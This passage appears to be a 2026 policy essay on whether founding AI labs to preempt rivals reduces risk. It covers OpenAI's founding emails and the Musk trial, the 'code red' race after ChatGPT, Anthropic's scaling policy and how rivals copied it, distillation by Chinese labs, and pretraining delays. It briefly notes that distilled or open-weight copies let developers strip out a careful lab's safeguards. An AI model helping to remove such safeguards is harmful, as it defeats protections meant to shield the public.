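### Why there is no single replacement rate

Suppliers tend to withdraw when they would lose little by it, often because substitutes exist. Google gave up a contract that was tiny compared with its revenue, and the United States gave up a weapon its generals didn't much want. Cases like these may therefore overstate how easily others would replace a supplier that gave up something scarce and valuable. Britain gave up more when it ended its slave trade, but it did so during a war that had already crippled several of its competitors.

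The historical record is also lopsided, because journalists write about a rival taking over a contract but have nothing to report when somebody declines to start a company and nobody else starts one like it. Such cases could be common, and in those cases the premise that someone else will do it was false.

The cases suggest that how fully others replace a supplier depends on the buyers and on how easily others can supply them. Replacement was nearly total when one well-funded buyer could choose among several capable sellers, as with Maven, or when one employee left a large team. It was partial in the oil estimates, where each additional barrel costs more to produce and buyers respond to the price. British colonies after 1807 came closest to no replacement, because Parliament had removed the buyers as well as the sellers.

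If one frontier lab closed in late 2026, its customers, much like the defence department, would have several comparable models to choose from within days. Competitors would quickly replace most of its sales. Its research would be harder to replace, and how much harder would depend on where its staff went and whether other labs had been waiting for its results or were about to reach them anyway. A founder deciding whether to start a lab in 2015 or 2021 faced a field with fewer sellers, so a low replacement rate was more plausible then than now.

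## The founding of OpenAI and the labs that followed

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would earn start-up-style pay. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the exchange from court filings.

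Altman covered the first two premises of the preemption argument in a few lines, but he didn't explain how a new lab would stop Google or change what it did. He also told Musk in June that a planned letter on regulation should wait until the lab was under way. They announced OpenAI that December.

The public can read these messages because Musk later sued. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines court exhibits with emails that OpenAI published to defend itself. Each side chose what helped its case, and the founders kept some subjects out of email. In December 2018, Altman told Musk he would rather not put fundraising or hardware plans in writing. The emails are therefore better evidence of what the founders told one another than of why they acted.

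### The rival they feared

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed in pre-trial testimony that around 2015 Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning.

Musk also distrusted the people in charge. He testified that Google's co-founder Larry Page dismissed the risks of AI and called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that insult. In February 2016 he wrote to colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He guessed that DeepMind's chance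 of creating "a deep mind" would pass 10 percent within two or three years.

Musk added that it's far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That may be sensible for a company trying to win, but it's bad advice for anyone deciding whether a dangerous project is justified, because people can justify almost anything if they fear a rival enough. The physicists who feared a German bomb had at least some excuse for overestimating Germany's progress, since Germany was at war with them and worked in secret.

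The released emails don't explain why Hassabis would be a worse person to develop AGI than Musk or Altman. DeepMind's founders had worried about the dangers of AI before OpenAI existed, and Musk had been one of their investors. The OpenAI founders' clearest objection was to anybody having sole control. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in a draft answer to a journalist that many AI agents of similar ability "could keep any one bad actor in check".

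This is a different argument from displacement. A second lab can reduce the danger of monopoly even if the first carries on as before. But it is also another lab that could lose control of AI, and it gives the first a reason to hurry. Brockman saw this conflict in January 2018, when he wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said OpenAI wasn't willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the same email, he proposed growing from about 100 staff at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later.

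### From donations to billions

OpenAI had to compete with Google for people before it had done any research. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and he asked Musk whether he could raise their pay. OpenAI gave each of them another $100,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so as not to sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. Donations fell far short of $1 billion. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from others.

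Computing power soon became the larger problem. In the summer of 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the scientist Musk had recruited from Google, wrote that the smallest cluster needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times. OpenAI had 600 graphics chips and wanted 5,000. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other main AI lab, had about 100,000. The founders concluded that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. That July Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and suggested it might be "another reason to change course", so the founders could now cite China as a rival as well as Google, which they had not yet caught up with.

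They then fell out over who would run the company. Musk wanted majority equity and initial control, though he wrote that this control would "change quickly" as the board grew. In September Sutskever and Brockman told him that his plan could give him absolute control over AGI. They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. They also questioned Altman's motives and admitted that the prospect of money within two or three years had influenced their own decisions. Musk broke off the talks and said he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

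By early 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an adviser to Musk who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, thought OpenAI might be helping Google. He warned that a lab which published its research but couldn't seriously compete might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and use it at scale. This had already happened on a small scale. Sutskever had reported the previous July that DeepMind used an OpenAI algorithm to teach simulated figures to run and jump. He had earlier described sharing research as the right strategy for recruitment, at least in the short term, but it was also helping a competitor.

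Musk left the board in February 2018, after suggesting that only Tesla's money could make OpenAI a counterweight to Google. That month his associate Shivon Zilis, who also advised OpenAI, told him there was little chance of a good future unless somebody slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could do it. In December he said that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant compared with Google without dramatic change, and that it needed billions of dollars a year.

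OpenAI followed much of that advice without him. In March 2019 it created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, and OpenAI came to depend on it, despite having been founded as an alternative to another technology giant.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The promise is unusual, and it shows some of the willingness to step aside that a sincere founder should have. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and its founders had just spent a year disagreeing about whether they could trust each other.

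### What the trial settled

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission and enriching themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk testified that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which in 2015 had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". Altman gave a similar reason, telling the court that AGI couldn't be under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). He also recalled Musk suggesting that control of OpenAI might pass to his children if he died.

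The cross-examination was more informative than these statements, which both men had reason to make. Musk argued that AI was safe only in the hands of people who weren't trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was for-profit. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer spent hours implying that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, observed while the jury was out of the room that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

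None of this proves the founders' fears were insincere. A person can fear a technology and also want to control it, and the preemption argument lets them act on both motives at once. PC Gamer prints an undated note from the exhibits, probably by somebody at OpenAI. The writer felt they had to "get there first" and thought that being "the Kings of AI is not so bad".

On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the case. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises, and Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. The jury also didn't rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival, as Law360's *OpenAI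 Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes. The judge had told the lawyers beforehand that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, and the verdict didn't address whether founding OpenAI had made the world safer.

### What became of Google

OpenAI didn't displace Google. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind, which still trains frontier models.

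It did have a difficult summer in 2026. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late and several leading researchers had gone to competitors. In August Hassabis gave up running the unit to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Jeff Dean, a central figure in Google's AI work since the beginning, left to start a company. But Axios noted that Google still had its own chips, a cloud business and highly profitable products to pay for its AI work.

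If competition did push Hassabis aside, that would be an awkward success for the preemption argument. Many people considered him a good steward of powerful AI, according to Axios, and pressure from rivals can remove a cautious manager as easily as a reckless one. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff at the time of the change that they had to "accelerate all this work", but Google didn't attribute the move to late models, so the link to competition is uncertain.

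OpenAI did take some people Google wanted to keep. Musk testified that Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis all tried to hold on to Sutskever, and that Page never spoke to Musk again after Sutskever left. Without OpenAI, Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google, at least for a while. This was a kind of displacement, but Google still had enough talent and money to stay ahead for several more years.

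The founders came closer to their other aim, preventing a monopoly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now compete for the lead, and no single company controls the technology. OpenAI deserves some credit for that, but perhaps not much, because Facebook and Microsoft already had large AI research groups in 2015 and the money to challenge Google.

### A chain of distrust

Most of the labs that followed had founders who distrusted an existing one.

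| Lab | Founders' stated aim | Whom they distrusted | Early staff | Early money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | solve intelligence, then use it on other problems | no particular lab | universities, the games industry | Peter Thiel's fund, Jaan Tallinn, Musk |
| OpenAI, 2015 | AGI that benefits everyone | Google and DeepMind | Google, universities, start-ups | Musk and other donors |
| Anthropic, 2021 | safety research on frontier models | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI | Tallinn, then the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried |
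| xAI, 2023 | understand the universe | OpenAI, Microsoft and Google | DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Musk, then venture capital and Gulf investors |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | safe superintelligence, with no other product first | labs under commercial pressure | OpenAI and elsewhere | venture capital, later Alphabet and Nvidia |

DeepMind is the exception because it had almost no competitors to fear. Hassabis and Legg struggled to find backers for their ambitious scientific aim until they approached Thiel at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. When they sold the company to Google, they relied on a contract to restrain it and asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology. OpenAI's founders instead expected a rival lab to restrain Google.

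Dario Amodei and his colleagues had a closer view of the organisation they distrusted, OpenAI, where Amodei had led research. He has since stressed that the leaders of an AI company must have sincere motives. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3, the 2020 language model that made OpenAI's approach famous, so they took with them much of the knowledge needed to build its successor.

Musk repeated Altman's 2015 argument almost exactly when he launched xAI in July 2023. He said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but since that wasn't realistic, he would try to build it well. That March he had incorporated xAI and signed an open letter asking all labs for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The company's later record doesn't support the claim that it is the safer builder. Axios noted during the trial that xAI's Grok chatbot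 had posted racist messages and generated explicit images of children.

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, months after helping to remove Altman as chief executive and then regretting it. He founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, who left for Meta in 2025. The company promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. This plan avoids the pressure to release products quickly, and a lab with no products also gives its competitors less to react to. But the company raised about $3 billion in its first year, and its investors will eventually expect a return.

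Amodei, Musk and Sutskever had all held senior positions at OpenAI before they helped to found its competitors. This is stronger evidence that OpenAI led to the creation of other labs than a cluster of founding dates, because it shows where the founders' skills, reputations and grievances came from. But it doesn't prove that there would be fewer labs without OpenAI. Musk had the money and the motive to start one anyway, and Amodei, who had worked at Google before joining OpenAI, might have left Google to start one instead.

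In each case, the lab that had prompted the founding of a new one kept operating. Google, the company OpenAI's founders wanted to beat, even became a part-owner of two labs started by people who had left OpenAI. It invested in Anthropic from 2023, and its parent company, Alphabet, backed Safe Superintelligence in 2025.

### ChatGPT and the "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. According to The Atlantic, its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and didn't want to be second. This resembles the rush in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, where each firm moves early because it expects the other to. An estimated 100 million people were using ChatGPT within two months.

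Google already had a similar system, a conversational model called LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021 but hadn't given the public open access to. Two of the researchers behind it, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year after failing to persuade Google to release a chatbot. Shortly after ChatGPT appeared, Dean told staff that Google had to be more conservative than a small start-up, because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation.

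That caution didn't last. In December The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". The following month the Times described an internal presentation with plans for more than 20 new AI products and a faster review of whether they were fair and ethical. Google announced its Bard chatbot in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. When Pichai announced the merger of Brain and DeepMind in April, he said it would significantly accelerate Google's progress.

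This is unusually direct evidence that one lab made a rival behave worse. OpenAI led Google to take risks it had previously avoided, so in the accounting formula, g (the harm avoided because a rival behaves better) was negative in those months. The products themselves did little catastrophic harm, so the greater harm, if there was any, comes from the habits and investment that followed.

OpenAI's founders cited DeepMind in 2015 as their reason to start, and the pressure has since gone in both directions. The headline of Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* credits Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, with making OpenAI declare a "code red" of its own, which Altman did in December 2025. The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified before the trial that Hassabis had described being in a race that his company couldn't pull out of, according to PC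 Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. A decade after OpenAI's founding, Hassabis could cite competition from it as a reason to continue.

### Would the race have come anyway?

People who reject the acceleration charge can point out that the necessary techniques and computing power were spreading before OpenAI had much influence. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. Sutskever wrote that year that Google had used a hundred times the usual amount of computing power on a single project, and that he expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for several years. Other companies had also built chatbots, so somebody was going to have a hit. Shazeer and De Freitas had opened theirs, Character.AI, to the public two months before ChatGPT, and Anthropic had built one that it hadn't released.

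This is persuasive about whether a race would have started, but less so about when. Google had kept LaMDA from the public for a year and a half and was still giving its reasons for caution after ChatGPT came out. Character.AI's chatbot hadn't caused a code red at Google, as ChatGPT did. Nor can the scaling results that supposedly made the race inevitable be treated as an outside force that would have been there in any case. OpenAI staff published the best-known early measurements of how language models improve with size in January 2020 and followed them with GPT-3. Those results helped persuade investors and competitors that spending more would work.

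If OpenAI had never existed, the public race could plausibly have been delayed by a year or two, but a decade seems implausible given how many companies had the researchers and chips. Even the shorter delay would have been valuable if people had used it for safety research or regulation, though they might not have.

These are guesses, because nobody can compare this world with one in which Musk ignored Altman's email. Google's plans for LaMDA from before November 2022 would be the most useful missing evidence, since they would show how long Google intended to wait before releasing it when no competitor was forcing it to.

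## Anthropic's effect on rivals' safety practices and speed

Competition from OpenAI made Google less cautious in the winter of 2022. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI two years earlier, wanted a careful company to make its competitors more cautious. Anthropic is the fullest test so far of whether influence on rivals can justify entering the field, because its leaders have explained how that influence should work, and its policies and products have known dates, so they can be compared with what rivals did next.

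### From safety research to the lead

The founders first argued that safety research required advanced models. In its *Core Views* essay of March 2023, Anthropic said the worst safety problems might appear only in very capable models, so researchers needed such models to study them. The company said it had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also said it generally didn't publish its capabilities work because it didn't want to speed up progress. A lab slightly behind the frontier can also study capable models, delay releasing them, and keep its capabilities work private.

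Shaya Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes how that position changed. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit in the late summer of 2026. Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh wasn't there for the early years, but the 2023 essay fits this description of that period.

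Investors seem to have heard two different plans. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early backer, understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier, according to accounts that circulated on the forum LessWrong after the company released Claude 3 in March 2024. But in April 2023, TechCrunch had reported on a pitch to investors in which Anthropic proposed a model ten times as capable as the best of the day and argued that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The pitch is better evidence of the company's intentions than a recollection of a private conversation, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have ever promised in writing to stay behind.

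### How a careful lab could change its rivals

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei explains how a careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry. It publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, and detailed risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. Its responsible practices also attract talented people, so competitors have to match those practices. Amodei tells new recruits who came because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this.

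This mechanism is plausible, since labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, and he sees the exchange only from Anthropic's side. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic values. Competitors could then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

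Recruiting a rival's safety researchers can also make that rival less careful. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. His departure may have made OpenAI want to keep other researchers like him, which is the effect Amodei hopes for, but in the meantime OpenAI had one fewer senior person arguing for caution. If safety-minded researchers concentrate in one company, the others have fewer of them when they make dangerous decisions.

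Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. But after the White House accord in September, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place", a comment Amodei has since agreed the company could have handled better. Leading also accelerates the field, as Amodei admits, so if a company in second place had nearly as much influence, Anthropic could get most of the benefit while accelerating the field less.

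### What rivals copied

The best-documented example of Anthropic's influence dates from when it was behind. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model available. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More capable models would need stronger safeguards, and Anthropic would pause training if it couldn't provide them. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework five months after that.

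| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it grades danger | AI Safety Levels | low, medium, high or critical, in each of four areas | Critical Capability Levels, in each of four areas |
| How often it tests | each time effective training compute grows 4-fold | each time it doubles | each time it grows 6-fold |
| If safeguards fall short | pause training or delay release | no release above "medium", no further development above "high" | may put release or development on hold |

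All three policies share the same basic design. Each company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, tests for them whenever computing power has grown by a fixed multiple, and ties stronger safeguards to the results. The three companies are unlikely to have come up with this design independently within eight months. In October 2023, OpenAI explained why it preferred the name "risk-informed development policy" to "responsible scaling policy", so it clearly knew of the earlier idea. Google copied the design but not the firm promise to stop, and committed itself only to considering a halt.

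The design came partly from the nonprofit now called METR, which Anthropic had consulted and which published its own explanation of responsible scaling policies a week after Anthropic published its policy. Governments also pressed for such policies. Before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and listed "responsible capability scaling" among the practices it wanted. OpenAI announced its preparedness team a few days before that summit. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the next one, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI published theirs close to that deadline, though xAI's was a draft.

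The summits therefore explain the timing better than competition for recruits does. Anthropic's policy probably explains much of the content, because it gave officials a working example to ask other companies to follow. It remains unclear whether the example had to come from a frontier lab. METR could have drafted the same policy without training any models, but officials would have found it harder to call the idea practical if no developer had adopted it. California has since passed a law, SB 53, that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic supported the act, and Amodei counts the company's role in passing it among its costly choices.

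In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level of safeguards in its safety framework, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI applied its own "high" safeguards for biology to a new agent that July, and in August Google DeepMind reported that a Gemini model had reached an early-warning threshold for the same kind of danger. This sequence is consistent with Anthropic influencing its rivals, but the companies' models were also reaching similar abilities in the same few months. OpenAI had already warned in February that its models were close to the "high" threshold.

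Anthropic had the least influence on the companies that needed it most. The preemption argument is about worse actors, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already among the more safety-conscious developers in 2023. The Chinese labs Moonshot and DeepSeek didn't sign the Seoul commitments. If g, the harm avoided because a rival behaves better, is large for careful rivals and close to zero for reckless ones, then the race to the top does little to reduce the danger that founders usually cite.

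### The promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause on its own. Version 3 of the policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the most demanding safeguards in the second group. Anthropic said a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements without collective action. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

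This is the preemption argument applied to staying in the field, and it may be correct. It is also evidence against the race to the top. Anthropic had hoped other companies would match its commitments, and it withdrew the most demanding one partly because they hadn't, which made it unsafe to keep. Competitors had copied the parts of the policy that demanded little of them, such as capability tests and published thresholds.

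Anthropic and OpenAI also adopted exceptions to their safety rules. In October 2024, Anthropic added a note that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI may have thought of this independently. Either way, both companies had made their safeguards depend partly on what the least careful developer does. If each company waits for the others to be strict, all of them could loosen their rules even though none wanted to.

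The change became one of the main criticisms of the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which dozens of prominent people signed in November 2026, accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement and published it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories include safety researchers, a co-founder of xAI, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. They can't all object to Anthropic for the same reason, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that the company has made AI more dangerous.

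In October, Amodei had answered a similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation. Calvin had listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed to contradict its warnings, including the new policy, compute deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply. Amodei defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility, described the spending as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and accepted responsibility for several mistakes. He also listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons, support for export controls on chips, and the dispute with the defence department.

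He also cited the model Claude Mythos, which the company held back for four months, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* notes that Anthropic sold a version of Mythos with guardrails two months after announcing that the model was too dangerous to release, and sympathizes with cynics who regard such warnings as marketing. A delay can be both prudent and good publicity. The four-month and two-month figures may count from different dates.

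Sacrifices like these show that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. In the accounting formula, they reduce the company's own harm. They don't show that a competitor behaved differently as a result, which is the claim the race to the top depends on.

### Near the frontier, then at the front

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the model had scored 174 on Epoch's index, which combines many capability tests. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. By November 17, Epoch had found that OpenAI's next model roughly tied the new record.

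Anthropic has stopped trying to stay behind the frontier. That doesn't show how much it has accelerated its rivals, because when one company sets a record, another might have set it a week later anyway. Zarkesh thinks the effect has been significant and describes three ways it happened: Anthropic pushed the frontier forward itself, Chinese labs trained on its models' outputs, and OpenAI and Google came under pressure to concentrate on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its competitors into both.

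Rivals have followed Anthropic's products at least as quickly as its policies.

| What Anthropic did | OpenAI's equivalent | Google's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | 3 months later | 8 months later |
| Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in a programmer's terminal, February 2025 | under 2 months later | 4 months later |

The comparison is rough, because a software tool and a company policy take different kinds of work. Other firms had built coding agents before Anthropic did, so OpenAI and Google might have released theirs at the same time even if Anthropic had not released one. But anyone who accepts the first row as evidence of a race to the top should accept the second as evidence of an ordinary race, since both infer influence from dates.

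An unreleased model can also speed up a rival. When OpenAI heard about Anthropic's first chatbot, it hurried to release ChatGPT. Anthropic could have avoided this effect only by not building a chatbot or by keeping its plans secret.

Amodei's best answer to the charge that Anthropic accelerated AI development is that extra time is more valuable now than it was in 2023. In his September essay, he says a pause would have made little sense then because the models were so weak that researchers could not have learned much from them about deception or other dangerous behaviour. Studying them for that purpose would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Today's models are far more informative, so he now wants to slow down.

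Suppose he is right, and early competition made every generation of models arrive six months sooner. Researchers would still have had as much time between the first informative models and the first dangerous ones, and would have lost only six months in which, on his view, they could have learned little. But governments would have lost six months for passing laws, and companies would have lost six months for improving their security, which doesn't require an advanced model.

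The same reasoning counts against acceleration now, because acceleration shortens the period that Amodei considers most valuable. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR researchers, invited by Anthropic to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They thought much of the increase came from AI's own help. The Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a company will find it harder to give up the speed-up if it earns money from it.

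### Copying by distillation

Labs can learn from a competitor's model without seeing how it works. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities through research. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller ones, but their terms of service usually forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

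In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of training their own models on Claude's outputs on a large scale. By its count, the labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day.

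Moonshot also makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it was about three months behind the best closed models on sale in early December. Nobody knows how long the gap would be without distillation. Moonshot has capable researchers, and it could have questioned OpenAI's or Google's models instead, so Anthropic's disappearance would have removed only part of the help. The exchanges Anthropic counted came from before February, so they can't show how much Moonshot has relied on Claude since.

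Distillation also matters to the preemption argument because a developer who copies a careful lab's model can keep its abilities and leave out its safeguards. Once someone publishes the weights, users can remove any remaining safeguards. If Anthropic's research makes an open-weight model arrive even a few weeks sooner, some of the benefit of being careful with Claude is lost. The short lag also limits how a leading lab can use its head start, since a similar model may be available to everyone by the time the lab has spent three months checking its own.

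Amodei has responded by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control and by supporting tighter controls on chips. Both measures make copying harder. But Zarkesh worries that Anthropic's hawkish attitude towards China has made international cooperation less likely. If so, measures that reduce harm from distillation could also make it harder for countries to agree to slow down.

### A delay of six weeks

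On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would use the time, at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research.

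Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much these steps would delay dangerous AI. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran similar calculations in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | AI Futures Project's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | not estimated |
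| 14-day wait for every new model | full automation of AI research 2 weeks later, nearly all office work 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait for every new model | not given separately | 126 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | full automation of AI research 2 months later, nearly all office work 3.5–5 months later | not estimated as a range |

The six-week delay has so little effect because staff can keep improving methods and running smaller experiments in the meantime, then use what they learn when pretraining begins. Lifland suspects the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The waiting period causes a longer delay because it applies to every new model, though researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only a little worse. The two sets of figures support each other less than they seem to, because Gould and Bostock used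 the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI will speed up research.

Critics found the steps inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, but changed the 50 to 85 after seeing the details. Amodei himself wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas the steps Anthropic has taken on its own would gain weeks.

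Amodei replies that six weeks is substantial when the leading companies are so close together, and he has promised to extend the delay if safety work isn't far enough along by January. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because the delay could cost Anthropic much of its lead over OpenAI while barely changing when the world gets dangerous AI. A small direct effect would matter less if the delay persuaded other companies to make similar sacrifices. Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although other news may have been responsible.

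The delay also shows that Anthropic was still willing to slow down after it dropped its promise to pause. But outsiders can no longer hold it to that promise, and Anthropic now decides for itself when to delay, how long to wait and what counts as enough progress.

### When distrust of rivals becomes necessary

Several people who left Anthropic in 2026 thought its staff were sincere, which made them more worried about the argument that kept those staff working. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September after doing pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no one else will act responsibly. Coxon argued that a private company shouldn't gamble on solving alignment at speed unless it is extraordinarily confident that no better path exists.

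Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that former colleagues believe less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton chose to join METR. Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, so the remedy has to come from outside, through disclosure, independent checks and rules that let companies slow down together.

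Many employees elsewhere have reached a similar view. In July, 1,386 people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI research. If Anthropic helped persuade the signatories, their support is evidence for the race to the top. Their support also weakens the claim that Anthropic's competitors are indifferent to the danger, which was part of the case for founding the company.

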